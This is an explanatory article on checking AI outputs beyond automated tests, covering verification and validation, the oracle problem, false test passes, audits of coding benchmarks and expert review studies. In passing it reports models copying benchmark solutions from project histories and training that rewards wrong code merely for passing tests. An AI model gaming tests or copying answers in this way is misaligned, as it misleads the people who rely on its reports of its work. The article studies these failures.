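# Checking AI outputs against facts and goals, beyond automated tests

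## What would it mean for an AI output to be right?

People ask AI models for computer programs, data analyses, research summaries and mathematical proofs, and often get back more than anyone has time to read closely. Software therefore does much of the checking. A programmer uses a test suite, which automatically runs the output on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A mathematician uses a program that checks every step of a proof. These checks are fast and catch many mistakes, but an output can pass all of them and still be false about the world or useless for the purpose behind the request. Catching those two failures takes other methods, such as expert review, fact checking and examination by a second AI model. Most of the terms for discussing these failures come from software engineering, where people ran into the problem decades before machines wrote much of the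 code.

### Four levels

Someone who calls an output "right" may mean any of these:

1. It is well formed. The program runs, the file opens, the proof is in a language the proof checker can read.
2. It passes its tests.
3. It is true of the world. Whatever it states or presupposes about meters, patients, statutes or anything else outside itself is so.
4. It serves the stated aim, which is what the person who requested the output wants to be true or possible once they have it.

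The order is roughly by difficulty, but an output can meet a harder standard without meeting an easier one. A true answer can fail a badly written test, and a rough answer with a few errors is sometimes all the requester needed.

In an invented example, a charity wants to find homes that use so little electricity that the people in them may be going without heat. One of its workers asks an AI model for a script to average a file of daily readings from household meters. The script is well formed: it reads the file, runs without an error and prints a number. The model also supplies tests, all of which the script passes. One gives it the readings 8, 10 and 12 and checks that the answer is 10 kilowatt-hours, and another checks that a blank row doesn't cause a crash.

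The worker then runs the script on a street of five homes, and it prints an average of 10,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The arithmetic is correct, but the meters report watt-hours, a unit a thousand times smaller, and the script treats every number as kilowatt-hours. The tests couldn't catch the error because their made-up readings were in the same wrong unit. Anyone who knows that an American home uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would see at once that something was wrong, but a worker who doesn't know that might paste the figure into a report.

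Suppose somebody does notice and corrects the units. The script now prints 10 kilowatt-hours a day, which is true, but the charity still can't use that figure. The five readings behind the average are 11, 12, 10, 16 and 1, and the average would be the same if every home used exactly 10. It doesn't show that one home uses only 1 kilowatt-hour, and that is the home the charity hoped to find. The worker asked for an average when the charity needed something else, such as a list of the lowest users.

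### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" for checking that an output meets its specification, the written description of what it must do or contain, and "validation" for checking that it serves the stated aim in the world. GlobalSpec's extract from *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with the usual mnemonic, from 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

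The mnemonic is easy to get backwards, but NASA's systems engineering handbook defines both terms explicitly. According to its section *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification proves that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. According to NASA's *Product Verification*, engineers and technicians usually run verification tests in a controlled setting, with instruments, while validation takes place under realistic conditions and concerns use by typical users. The handbook also discusses systems that complete verification and then fail validation. NASA's *Product Validation* recommends talking frequently with the people who will use the product, and warns that a late failure can mean redesign or even cancellation.

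Test suites and machine-checked proofs are both forms of verification. If the specification for the electricity script is "return the mean of the readings, labelled in kilowatt-hours", the first version met it.

Steve Easterbrook's *The difference between verification and validation* (2010) reproduces definitions he drafted in the 1990s for NASA's centre for independent software checking. He described verification as relatively objective and validation as "extremely subjective", because validation involves judging how well a system meets a real need. A reader objected that such judgements are better left to the market, because experts once thought a home computer was a foolish idea and strict validation might have killed the product. Easterbrook agreed for much consumer software, but held that validation is crucial for safety-critical software. His reason, for which he gave no figures, was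 that most software-related accidents come from developers misunderstanding the situation in which their program would be used.

Some of this work seems too factual to call subjective. For example, you can check whether a meter reports watt-hours in the manufacturer's manual. Deciding which facts matter and what the requester actually wants takes judgement.

### From the specification to the aim

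A program that meets its specification achieves what its owner wants only if certain assumptions about the world are true. The standard explanation comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and writing down what a system is for. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, drawn from that paper, distinguishes three kinds of statement. A requirement says what the customer wants to be true in the world, so it corresponds to the stated aim. A specification describes something a programmer can build directly. A domain assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for meeting the specification to achieve the aim, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what the program does.

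Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained why all three are necessary. A program touches the world only at certain points, such as a sensor, a button or a file, and a specification may mention only what happens at those points. The customer usually cares about something further off. Domain assumptions fill in the causal steps between. In symbols, with D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement:

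D, S ⊢ R

The sign in the middle means that R can be deduced from D and S. Jackson insisted that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment, so every fact about the world that it uses has to be on the list, where someone can check it.

In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) apply the formula to a railway crossing. The requirement is that the gate be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The specification doesn't guarantee the requirement by itself, but it does when combined with two domain assumptions: the gate comes down within 10 seconds, and trains travel at less than 20 metres a second. A train then needs more than 10 seconds to cover the 200 metres, so the gate is down before it arrives.

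The argument can break in three places.

- The specification may demand too little. If the gate really takes 15 seconds, then 200 metres is too short a warning for trains near the speed limit.
- A domain assumption may be false. If the railway brings in trains that run at 30 metres a second, one can reach the crossing in under seven seconds, with the gate still on its way down. The software has done exactly what its specification demands.
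- The requirement may be the wrong one. What people want is that nobody gets hit. Godfrey and colleagues point out that cars and pedestrians may not have time to clear the tracks, and that the descending gate might get in their way.

When the deduction fails, Godfrey and colleagues offer three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the domain knowledge, or weaken the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge deserves some suspicion, because almost any argument can be made valid by adding enough assumptions, and those assumptions may be false even when they are written down.

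*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, describes a requirement that an aircraft's reverse thrust work only while the aircraft is moving on the runway, because reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is very dangerous in flight. Software can't sense that movement directly, but it can detect pulses from sensors on the wheels, so the specification enabled reverse thrust if and only if the pulses were on. This meets the requirement if the pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw, and the pilot was unable to engage reverse thrust. The plane overshot the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Several factors contributed, but a test suite could have tried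 every pattern of wheel pulses without finding anything wrong.

An assumption can also hold in one place and fail in another. Easterbrook's example is a door lock with passwords, which works in an office but fails in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember their own. Similarly, a script that is correct for one make of meter may be wrong for another.

In the electricity case, the wrong unit is a false domain assumption. The average is too weak a specification, because even with the right units, nobody can deduce from it which homes use very little. The charity's aim might also be flawed, because low electricity use is only a stand-in for hardship. It picks out empty flats and misses a family that heats with gas and can't pay for it.

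Easterbrook turned the scheme into four questions. Does the program satisfy its specification? Do the specification and the domain assumptions together satisfy the requirements? Has anyone missed a requirement? Has anyone missed a relevant fact about the domain? Software can often check the first. It could in principle check the second if people wrote everything down precisely enough, but in practice people do this by hand, if at all. The search for missing requirements and facts has no natural end. Easterbrook imagined, for example, mice stowing away in the wheel compartment and spinning the wheels in flight. An analyst has to judge which possibilities are likely or serious enough to guard against.

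### The oracle problem

Even a single result may be hard to check. Testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a result is right, such as a stored answer, a rule or a person. For the readings 8, 10 and 12, the oracle is a stored 10, which anyone can work out in their head. Nobody has a stored answer for the charity's real file, and if they had one they wouldn't need the script. Many tasks have no quick way to tell right results from wrong ones, which is called the oracle problem. Some tasks don't have this problem. For example, finding the factors of a large number can take a very long time, but multiplying them together to check the answer is quick.

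*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. It defines an ideal "ground truth" oracle, a check that always gives the right answer, which nobody can know except in trivial cases. It then judges real oracles against this ideal. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general, no test oracle is both. An oracle that gives false passes, meaning it accepts wrong outputs, is unsound.

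Most of the surveyed work looks for automatic substitutes, and the electricity script would pass the main ones. The largest group, 317 publications, uses a formal specification as the oracle, and the script meets its specification. Another 245 derive an oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a known relationship between results. The script would pass a check that the average doubles when every reading doubles, even though its average is in the wrong units. A further 76 rely on implicit signs of failure such as a crash, which reveal only obvious faults, and the script doesn't crash.

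Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic oracle is available, the final source of oracle information is a person, who may have informal expectations and knowledge of the domain. The person who knows roughly how much electricity a home uses in a day is such an oracle. But human checking is expensive, and people make mistakes. Cem Kaner, who teaches software testing, argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that oracles are heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Someone who expects about 10 kilowatt-hours a day might reject an accurate reading of 60 from a home that charges two electric cars.

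### What an audit adds

An audit examines outputs against evidence that the automated checks did not use. For example, an auditor could read the meter's manual, compare one home's figure with its electricity bill, or ask the charity worker what she plans to do with the average. More tests with made-up readings in kilowatt-hours, however many, would not add this kind of evidence. The auditor reports findings, each of which is a specific fault together with the evidence for it. "The numbers look high" is a suspicion until the auditor can show that the script treats the readings as kilowatt-hours, that the manual gives the unit as watt-hours, and that one home's bill lists 11 kilowatt-hours for a day on which the file has 11,000.

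Who can check the argument depends on which part is in doubt. Jackson recommends checking domain assumptions through careful study and discussion with domain experts. For checking the purpose, NASA wants the expected operators or users to do the validation whenever possible. A meter engineer would catch the unit error in the electricity script within minutes, and a careful outsider with the manual might too. But the engineer could approve the corrected average without knowing why the charity wanted it. The charity worker is well placed to see that an average won't help her, but she may not know what a watt-hour is. Another AI model can also audit the output if it is given the manual and the aim. If it is given only the script and its tests, it has no evidence beyond what the tests already used.

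Auditors also make mistakes. They may consult the manual for the wrong model of meter and report an error that isn't there. NASA tells its engineers to stop when they find a discrepancy and determine whether the product or the checking procedure is at fault before anyone changes the product.

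## What does passing a test suite show?

Passing a check rules out only the faults that the check could have caught. Programs routinely go through syntax checks, type checks and tests.

Syntax checks and type checks both examine a program without running it. A syntax check establishes that the text follows the grammar of the programming language. A type check establishes that the program never puts one kind of value where another belongs, such as a customer's name where it needs a number. The charity's electricity script would pass both checks with the wrong units, because watt-hours and kilowatt-hours are both numbers. A programmer can declare them as separate types, and the type checker will then flag any mix-up inside the program. But someone still has to declare which unit the meters' file uses, and a wrong declaration would also pass the type check.

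A test suite runs the program on specific inputs and compares each result with an expected one. Programmers call each comparison an assertion. Passing shows that the results matched what the test writer specified for those inputs in that computing environment.

Tests of a change to existing software usually serve two purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and should pass on the new, as evidence that the change solves the problem, and "pass-to-pass" tests as evidence that it hasn't broken anything else. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) draw a weaker conclusion from the same results. They say a fail-to-pass test is only known to distinguish the old program from one particular fix, and may contain only one example of what the software is supposed to do.

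Code can pass its tests and still be insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,030 runs in which coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, tried to write or repair security-sensitive code. In 170 of them, the code parsed and passed the available tests but still had a confirmed security hole. One program built an operating-system command from whatever a user typed, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests all passed because they used only harmless input. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents, but tests with only harmless input would miss the same hole in anyone's code.

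### How wrong outputs pass

The simplest cause of a false pass is an input that nobody tested, such as the attacker's. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. For each task, an agent receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. In one task, Django, a web framework, has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that skipped the conversion passed.

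Yu and colleagues used language models to write additional tests. They also had a model write subtly faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then write tests to reject those patches. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger suites rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Some of the rejections may be unfair, because additional tests can reject valid solutions. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that depended on details of the reference patch. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus had already strengthened two standard sets of short programming problems by giving them 80 times more tests.

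Testing more inputs doesn't help if the assertion is weak. Programmers often report coverage, the share of the code that a suite runs. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a test can run a line without checking what that line affects. A suite could run every line of the electricity script and assert only that it prints a number.

They also don't help when the expected values come from a wrong understanding, like the kilowatt-hours in the script's own tests. An even easier way to write a worthless test is to run the program and save its answer as the expected value, because the test then passes whether or not that answer was right.

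This is most likely when the same person or model writes both the code and the tests. A programmer who forgot that a file can contain negative readings will probably forget to test for them. Someone who misread the request will write tests based on the same misreading.

The last cause is how the output was chosen. Suppose a system writes many candidate programs and keeps one that passes. Trying more candidates gives it more chances to find a correct program, but also more chances to find a wrong one that happens to pass. Wu and colleagues describe older work by Long and Rinard on programs that search for bug fixes automatically. In that work, wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, and when the system accepted an early pass, enlarging the search led it to find fewer correct fixes. Training can have a similar effect. If a model is rewarded whenever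 its code passes, a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training also reinforces whatever produced the wrong one.

### How correct outputs fail

A test can also be too strict. If a test for the electricity script requires the exact text "10.0 kWh", it will reject a script that prints "10 kWh". This risk is common when the expected result comes from one existing solution, since there are usually other good ones. Wu and colleagues report that in one set of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 were written differently from the developers' own patch, and some changed a different part of the program.

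Benchmark builders have struggled with faulty tests for years. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tests in the original SWE-bench rejected correct work. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports that an audit of 138 of those 500 still found faulty tests. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Its tests also came from the history of real software projects, and according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, people had checked them for relevance and for flakiness (passing on one run and failing on the next).

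### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audits that benchmark too. It covers the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter processed each task's instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that graded those attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

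- AI agents investigated each flagged task inside a working copy of the project, where they could run tests, read nearby code and study how the attempts had failed. Access to the code mattered because an instruction that looks vague by itself may be clear to anyone who knows the project's conventions. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
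- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They first formed an opinion from the task description, the tests and the reference solution, and only then looked at the filter's analysis. They gave each task a label and a severity rating, and passed on disagreements for further investigation. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

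1. Overly strict tests insist on details of implementation that the instructions never mention.
2. Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
3. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
4. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false rejections. The engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agents' review in 74% of cases. The two differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' review for only 4.1%. This disagreement is worrying because false passes, unlike false rejections, leave no failure for someone to investigate.

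OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of the whole set and classes 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable, in some cases because a test required the exact name that the original programmer had given to a piece of code. OpenAI's estimate also counts tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two figures don't conflict.

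OpenAI blames the tests' original purpose, which is to confirm one specific change. Programmers often write them after a long discussion that the benchmark leaves out, and they have no reason to make the tests accept other valid solutions.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the best models were passing some of the broken tasks. Lax tests explain part of this, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement. Another explanation is that some models already had access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

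### How much a pass should change your mind

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 60% are correct. The test suite passes 98% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 588 of the 600 correct programs pass, and so do 120 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 708 programs that pass, 588 are correct, which is 83%:

P(correct | pass) = (0.60 × 0.98) / (0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.30) ≈ 0.83

The pass raised the chance of being correct from 60% to 83%, which is useful, but about one in six passing programs is still wrong. The increase depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. Here a correct program is about 3.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass multiplies the odds of being correct by 3.3, from 1.5:1 to 4.9:1.

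Now suppose the system can try each task up to five times and submits the first program that passes. For simplicity, assume the model always gets 600 of the tasks right and always gets the other 400 wrong, in a different way each time. Each wrong program has a 70% chance of failing the tests, so the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The system therefore ends up with a passing program on about 83% of those 400 tasks, which adds 333 false passes to the 600 real ones. Although the tests are the same and the model hasn't tried to cheat, a program that passes now has only a 64% chance of being correct.

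If training or repeated revision makes wrong programs pass as often as correct ones, the ratio of their pass rates falls to 1, and passing is no longer evidence that a program is correct.

| Situation | Correct and passing, per 1,000 | Wrong and passing, per 1,000 | Chance that a pass is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 588 | 120 | 83% |
| Up to five tries per task | 600 | 333 | 64% |
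| Wrong outputs pass as often as correct ones | 588 | 392 | 60% |
| Harder work, only 20% correct to begin with | 196 | 240 | 45% |
| Strict suite that passes only 70% of correct outputs | 420 | 120 | 78% |

The row for harder work uses the same suite as the original example. People who trust a suite on easy tasks tend to trust it on hard ones too, where most passes may be false. With the strict suite, a failure is weaker evidence that a program is wrong. In the original example, only 12 of the 292 failures (4%) are correct programs. With the strict suite, 180 of 460 are (39%), so a team that discards every failure loses many correct programs.

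The two pass rates in the example are invented, but such rates can be measured. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects correct and incorrect patches for each of 619 tasks, so anyone with a test suite can count how many of each kind pass. To limit the effect of optimisation, Wu and colleagues recommend withholding some tests until the system has chosen its final output, and reporting which tests it had access to before then. If the results of the withheld tests then help to choose the next attempt, they are no longer independent evidence.

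### Agents that write their own tests

In everyday use there is often no hidden test suite, and a coding agent stops when its own tests pass. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied this situation with BOBA-Bench, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a fresh conversation, in which the agent builds on the code it left after the previous request. After every request, hidden tests check the new feature and everything earlier, but the agent doesn't receive the results. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

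Ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The same models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. Compounding alone could produce a drop this large, since a 95% chance of success repeated 20 times leaves a 36% chance of no failures. Completion can be higher than that because agents sometimes repaired an earlier failure before the end of the chain. But an undetected mistake also made the next request more likely to fail. When Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models start the same requests from the human developers' correct code, the models failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than when they started from code containing their own undetected mistake.

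The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but a passing run barely predicted whether a submission would pass the hidden tests. Submissions that followed a passing run failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

For example, GPT-5.6 had added three labels that programmers can attach to functions in a toolkit for building command-line programs. Two of the labels also worked alone. The next request, made in a new conversation, was to let programmers combine the labels. The agent noticed that the labels were recent, decided that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them so that those two no longer worked alone. It tested the combined form and submitted its work after all 41 relevant tests passed. Two hidden tests from the earlier request failed.

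Cuadron and Gupta also had four models write test suites from only the description of a request. These suites passed the developers' correct code only 30–56% of the time. They rejected wrong code 13–84% of the time, with wide margins of error because there were few wrong programs to test. Claude Fable 5's suites passed 56% of the correct human code and 87% of the wrong code, which Fable 5 had written. If that held in general, a pass from such a suite would be evidence that the code was wrong. The 87% figure comes from only seven projects, but it fits the idea that a model's tests share the misreadings in its code.

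The most practical result is that average completion rose from 51% to 59% when agents were told that their code had failed and could repair it. After each failed request except the last, the agent got a short message that external verification had failed, with no explanation of what was wrong, and one chance to repair the code before the next request. The gain for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, its next request failed no more often than if the mistake had never happened. However, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked also rose by 3 to 9 points, probably because the agent came back to the code without the conversation in which it had written it.

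A more specific message helps more. In a separate experiment with two models, the bare message led to a repair about 30% of the time, compared with about 47% for a message that named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message for up to eight rounds raised the rate to 54–59% but took many more attempts. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half of them wiped out most of the benefit. An outside check can therefore be useful without being perfect. However, asking another model to review the code worked little better than chance.

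The 51% is probably somewhat unfair to the agents, because BOBA-Bench takes its hidden tests from project histories, as SWE-Bench Pro does. When Cuadron and Gupta had AI models investigate all 4,787 failed requests, they attributed 795, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the instructions or contradicted them. The benchmark also can't show whether a user would want the result, so that needs human review.

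### Are AI-written tests worse than human ones?

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) found that AI-written tests did about as well as mostly human-written ones in one project, a tool called Extractor that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, tests included. Leith compared its tests with those from Django and from the data analysis library Pandas, both written mostly by people. He took tests that had arrived with a change to the code, undid the change and ran the tests again. A good test should then fail. The AI-written tests failed 96.6% of the time, compared with 97.7% for Django and 95.4% for Pandas, and the margins of error overlap.

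When a test missed the change, usually its assertion held for both the old and the new behaviour. One Extractor change replaced a loose rule for recognising a data structure with a precise one, but the test's input happened to satisfy both. Leith also planted small artificial faults in the changed lines, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Individual tests caught only about half of these faults in all three projects.

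This is compatible with BOBA-Bench, because Leith's method treats the changed code as correct and checks whether a test would fail if someone undid the change. The test that expects 10 kilowatt-hours from the readings 8, 10 and 12 would do well by that standard, since it fails if someone breaks the averaging. So AI-written tests can be as good as human ones at catching changes to what a program already does and still be poor evidence that it does what the requester asked.

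*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared far more tests but in less depth, mainly by scanning test files for patterns. In agents' tests, 85% of assertions were specific enough to count as strong, compared with 88% in tests written by people. The agents' tests included nearly twice the variety of edge cases, such as empty lists and zeros, but also used more of the features that make tests flaky. This kind of scan can't show whether a test would catch a real fault.

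### Using agents to find gaps in test suites

Agents can be more useful as testers of code they didn't write. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, tried this on AtCoder, a programming-contest site where hidden official tests decide whether a submission is accepted. For each of 106 problems, an agent saw the problem statement and one human solution, then wrote tests meant to make incorrect programs fail. It never saw the official tests or the submissions. Xie and colleagues then ran its tests on 20,375 submissions that the official suites had accepted.

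A disagreement doesn't prove a bug, because the new test may be wrong. Xie and colleagues based the expected output on agreement among eight accepted human solutions to the same problem. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, confirmed that each input was legal. With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, 729 submissions failed in a repeatable way. In 125 of these cases the expected output was doubtful, because a larger set of accepted solutions supported the submission's output over that of the original eight. Xie and colleagues withdrew those cases, along with 15 that differed only by rounding. That left 589 wrong submissions, 2.9% of the sample, of which 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed.

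Four other agents, under the same rules, brought the total to 906, or 4.4%. People checked 203 of these findings and overturned none. The filtering was essential because, across the five agents, it removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the number of confirmed bugs.

The 4.4% is far below the 20% that Yu and colleagues found in SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that contest organisers write their tests to catch wrong solutions, while the SWE-bench tests were there to confirm a particular fix. The AtCoder suites also did better on their own than the agents' suites. When Xie and colleagues reran them on submissions that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6% of the bugs, compared with 91.9–93.2% for the agents' suites. The AtCoder suites rejected 1,136 wrong submissions that the Codex suites missed, so it is worth running both when both are available.

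## How do reviewers judge whether working output serves its purpose?

Reviewers judge whether an output serves its purpose in three main ways:

- The person responsible for the work decides whether to accept it.
- An expert compares it with another expert's version, without knowing which is which.
- Experts write down their criteria in advance as a rubric, and people or software grade the output against it.

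These methods can lead to different verdicts on the same output. Suppose the charity from the electricity example now asks for a list of homes that may be going without heat. The charity worker might accept the list because she can start visiting tomorrow. A housing analyst might prefer a colleague's list because it leaves out empty flats. The first list might still get full marks on a rubric if the rubric's author never thought of empty flats.

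### Accepting or rejecting the work

Acceptance review is routine in open-source software. Anyone can propose a patch, and a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) decides whether to merge it into the official code or ask for changes. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

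Four maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

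METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To see whether this was fair, the maintainers also looked at 31 failing patches covering 27 tasks. They found a valid fix for only one of those tasks.

Reviewers sometimes turn down good work, so METR needed a baseline. It included 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

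34% ÷ 68% = 50%

which means they accept its work half as often as they accept human work that was good enough to merge. The benchmark's tests pass all the human patches, so the test scores need no adjustment.

The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores on the adjusted scale, and 34.9 below without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

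The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It is also imprecise, because a sample of 47 has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The example model's adjusted score could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty.

The models also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their patches after comments from a maintainer. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. A maintainer's comments would probably help too, as the repairs in BOBA-Bench suggest. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

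More recent acceptance reviews show fast progress from a low start. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as product design and data analysis, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* now reports 41.3% for the model of that name and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, so both still fail on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six current models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

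### Comparing the work with an expert's version

An accept-or-reject decision depends on how high the reviewer sets the bar. In a blinded comparison the bar is another professional's work on the same task. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used this method to build OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It works as follows:

1. A professional turns a piece of real work into a task, with a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. These professionals had 14 years of experience on average.
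2. Other experts check that the task is realistic and clear.
3. A model receives the same request and files and produces its own deliverable.
4. Another expert in the same occupation sees the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, ranks them and explains the ranking.

The published comparisons cover 220 of the tasks. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

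The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The experts' explanations are more useful than the win rate for improving the work. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply files they had promised, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then used a longer prompt, whose instructions included turning each page into an image and inspecting it. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points.

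Reviewers may have given too much weight to appearance. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 48% on slides. Patwardhan and colleagues note that Claude was especially good at layout. They also note that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so the difference may have other causes. The blinding was also imperfect, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

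A comparison also can't show whether either version is good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic category, about 3% of all the ratings, covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version to the human's. In the remaining ratings, nearly half of the total, GPT-5's work was usable but the human's was better, and a client in a hurry might have been happy with it.

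The cost of checking has a large effect on whether the model saves any time. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, at a cost of $86. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, which is 90 times faster than the expert. But suppose the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version isn't better than a professional's. GPT-5's version was better 39% of the time, so the expert would redo 61% of the tasks:

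4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times faster than doing everything by hand. The estimate somewhat understates the time the model could save, because the expert would redo many usable deliverables, but it also leaves out the harm from any catastrophic error the reviewer misses.

GDPval also gives the model a complete and careful request, which real requesters often don't. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. If the request is wrong, as the charity's request for an average was, both versions may be equally useless.

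Scores have risen a lot since then. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That figure depends on how ties are counted, and Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than the previous Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

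### Writing the judgement down

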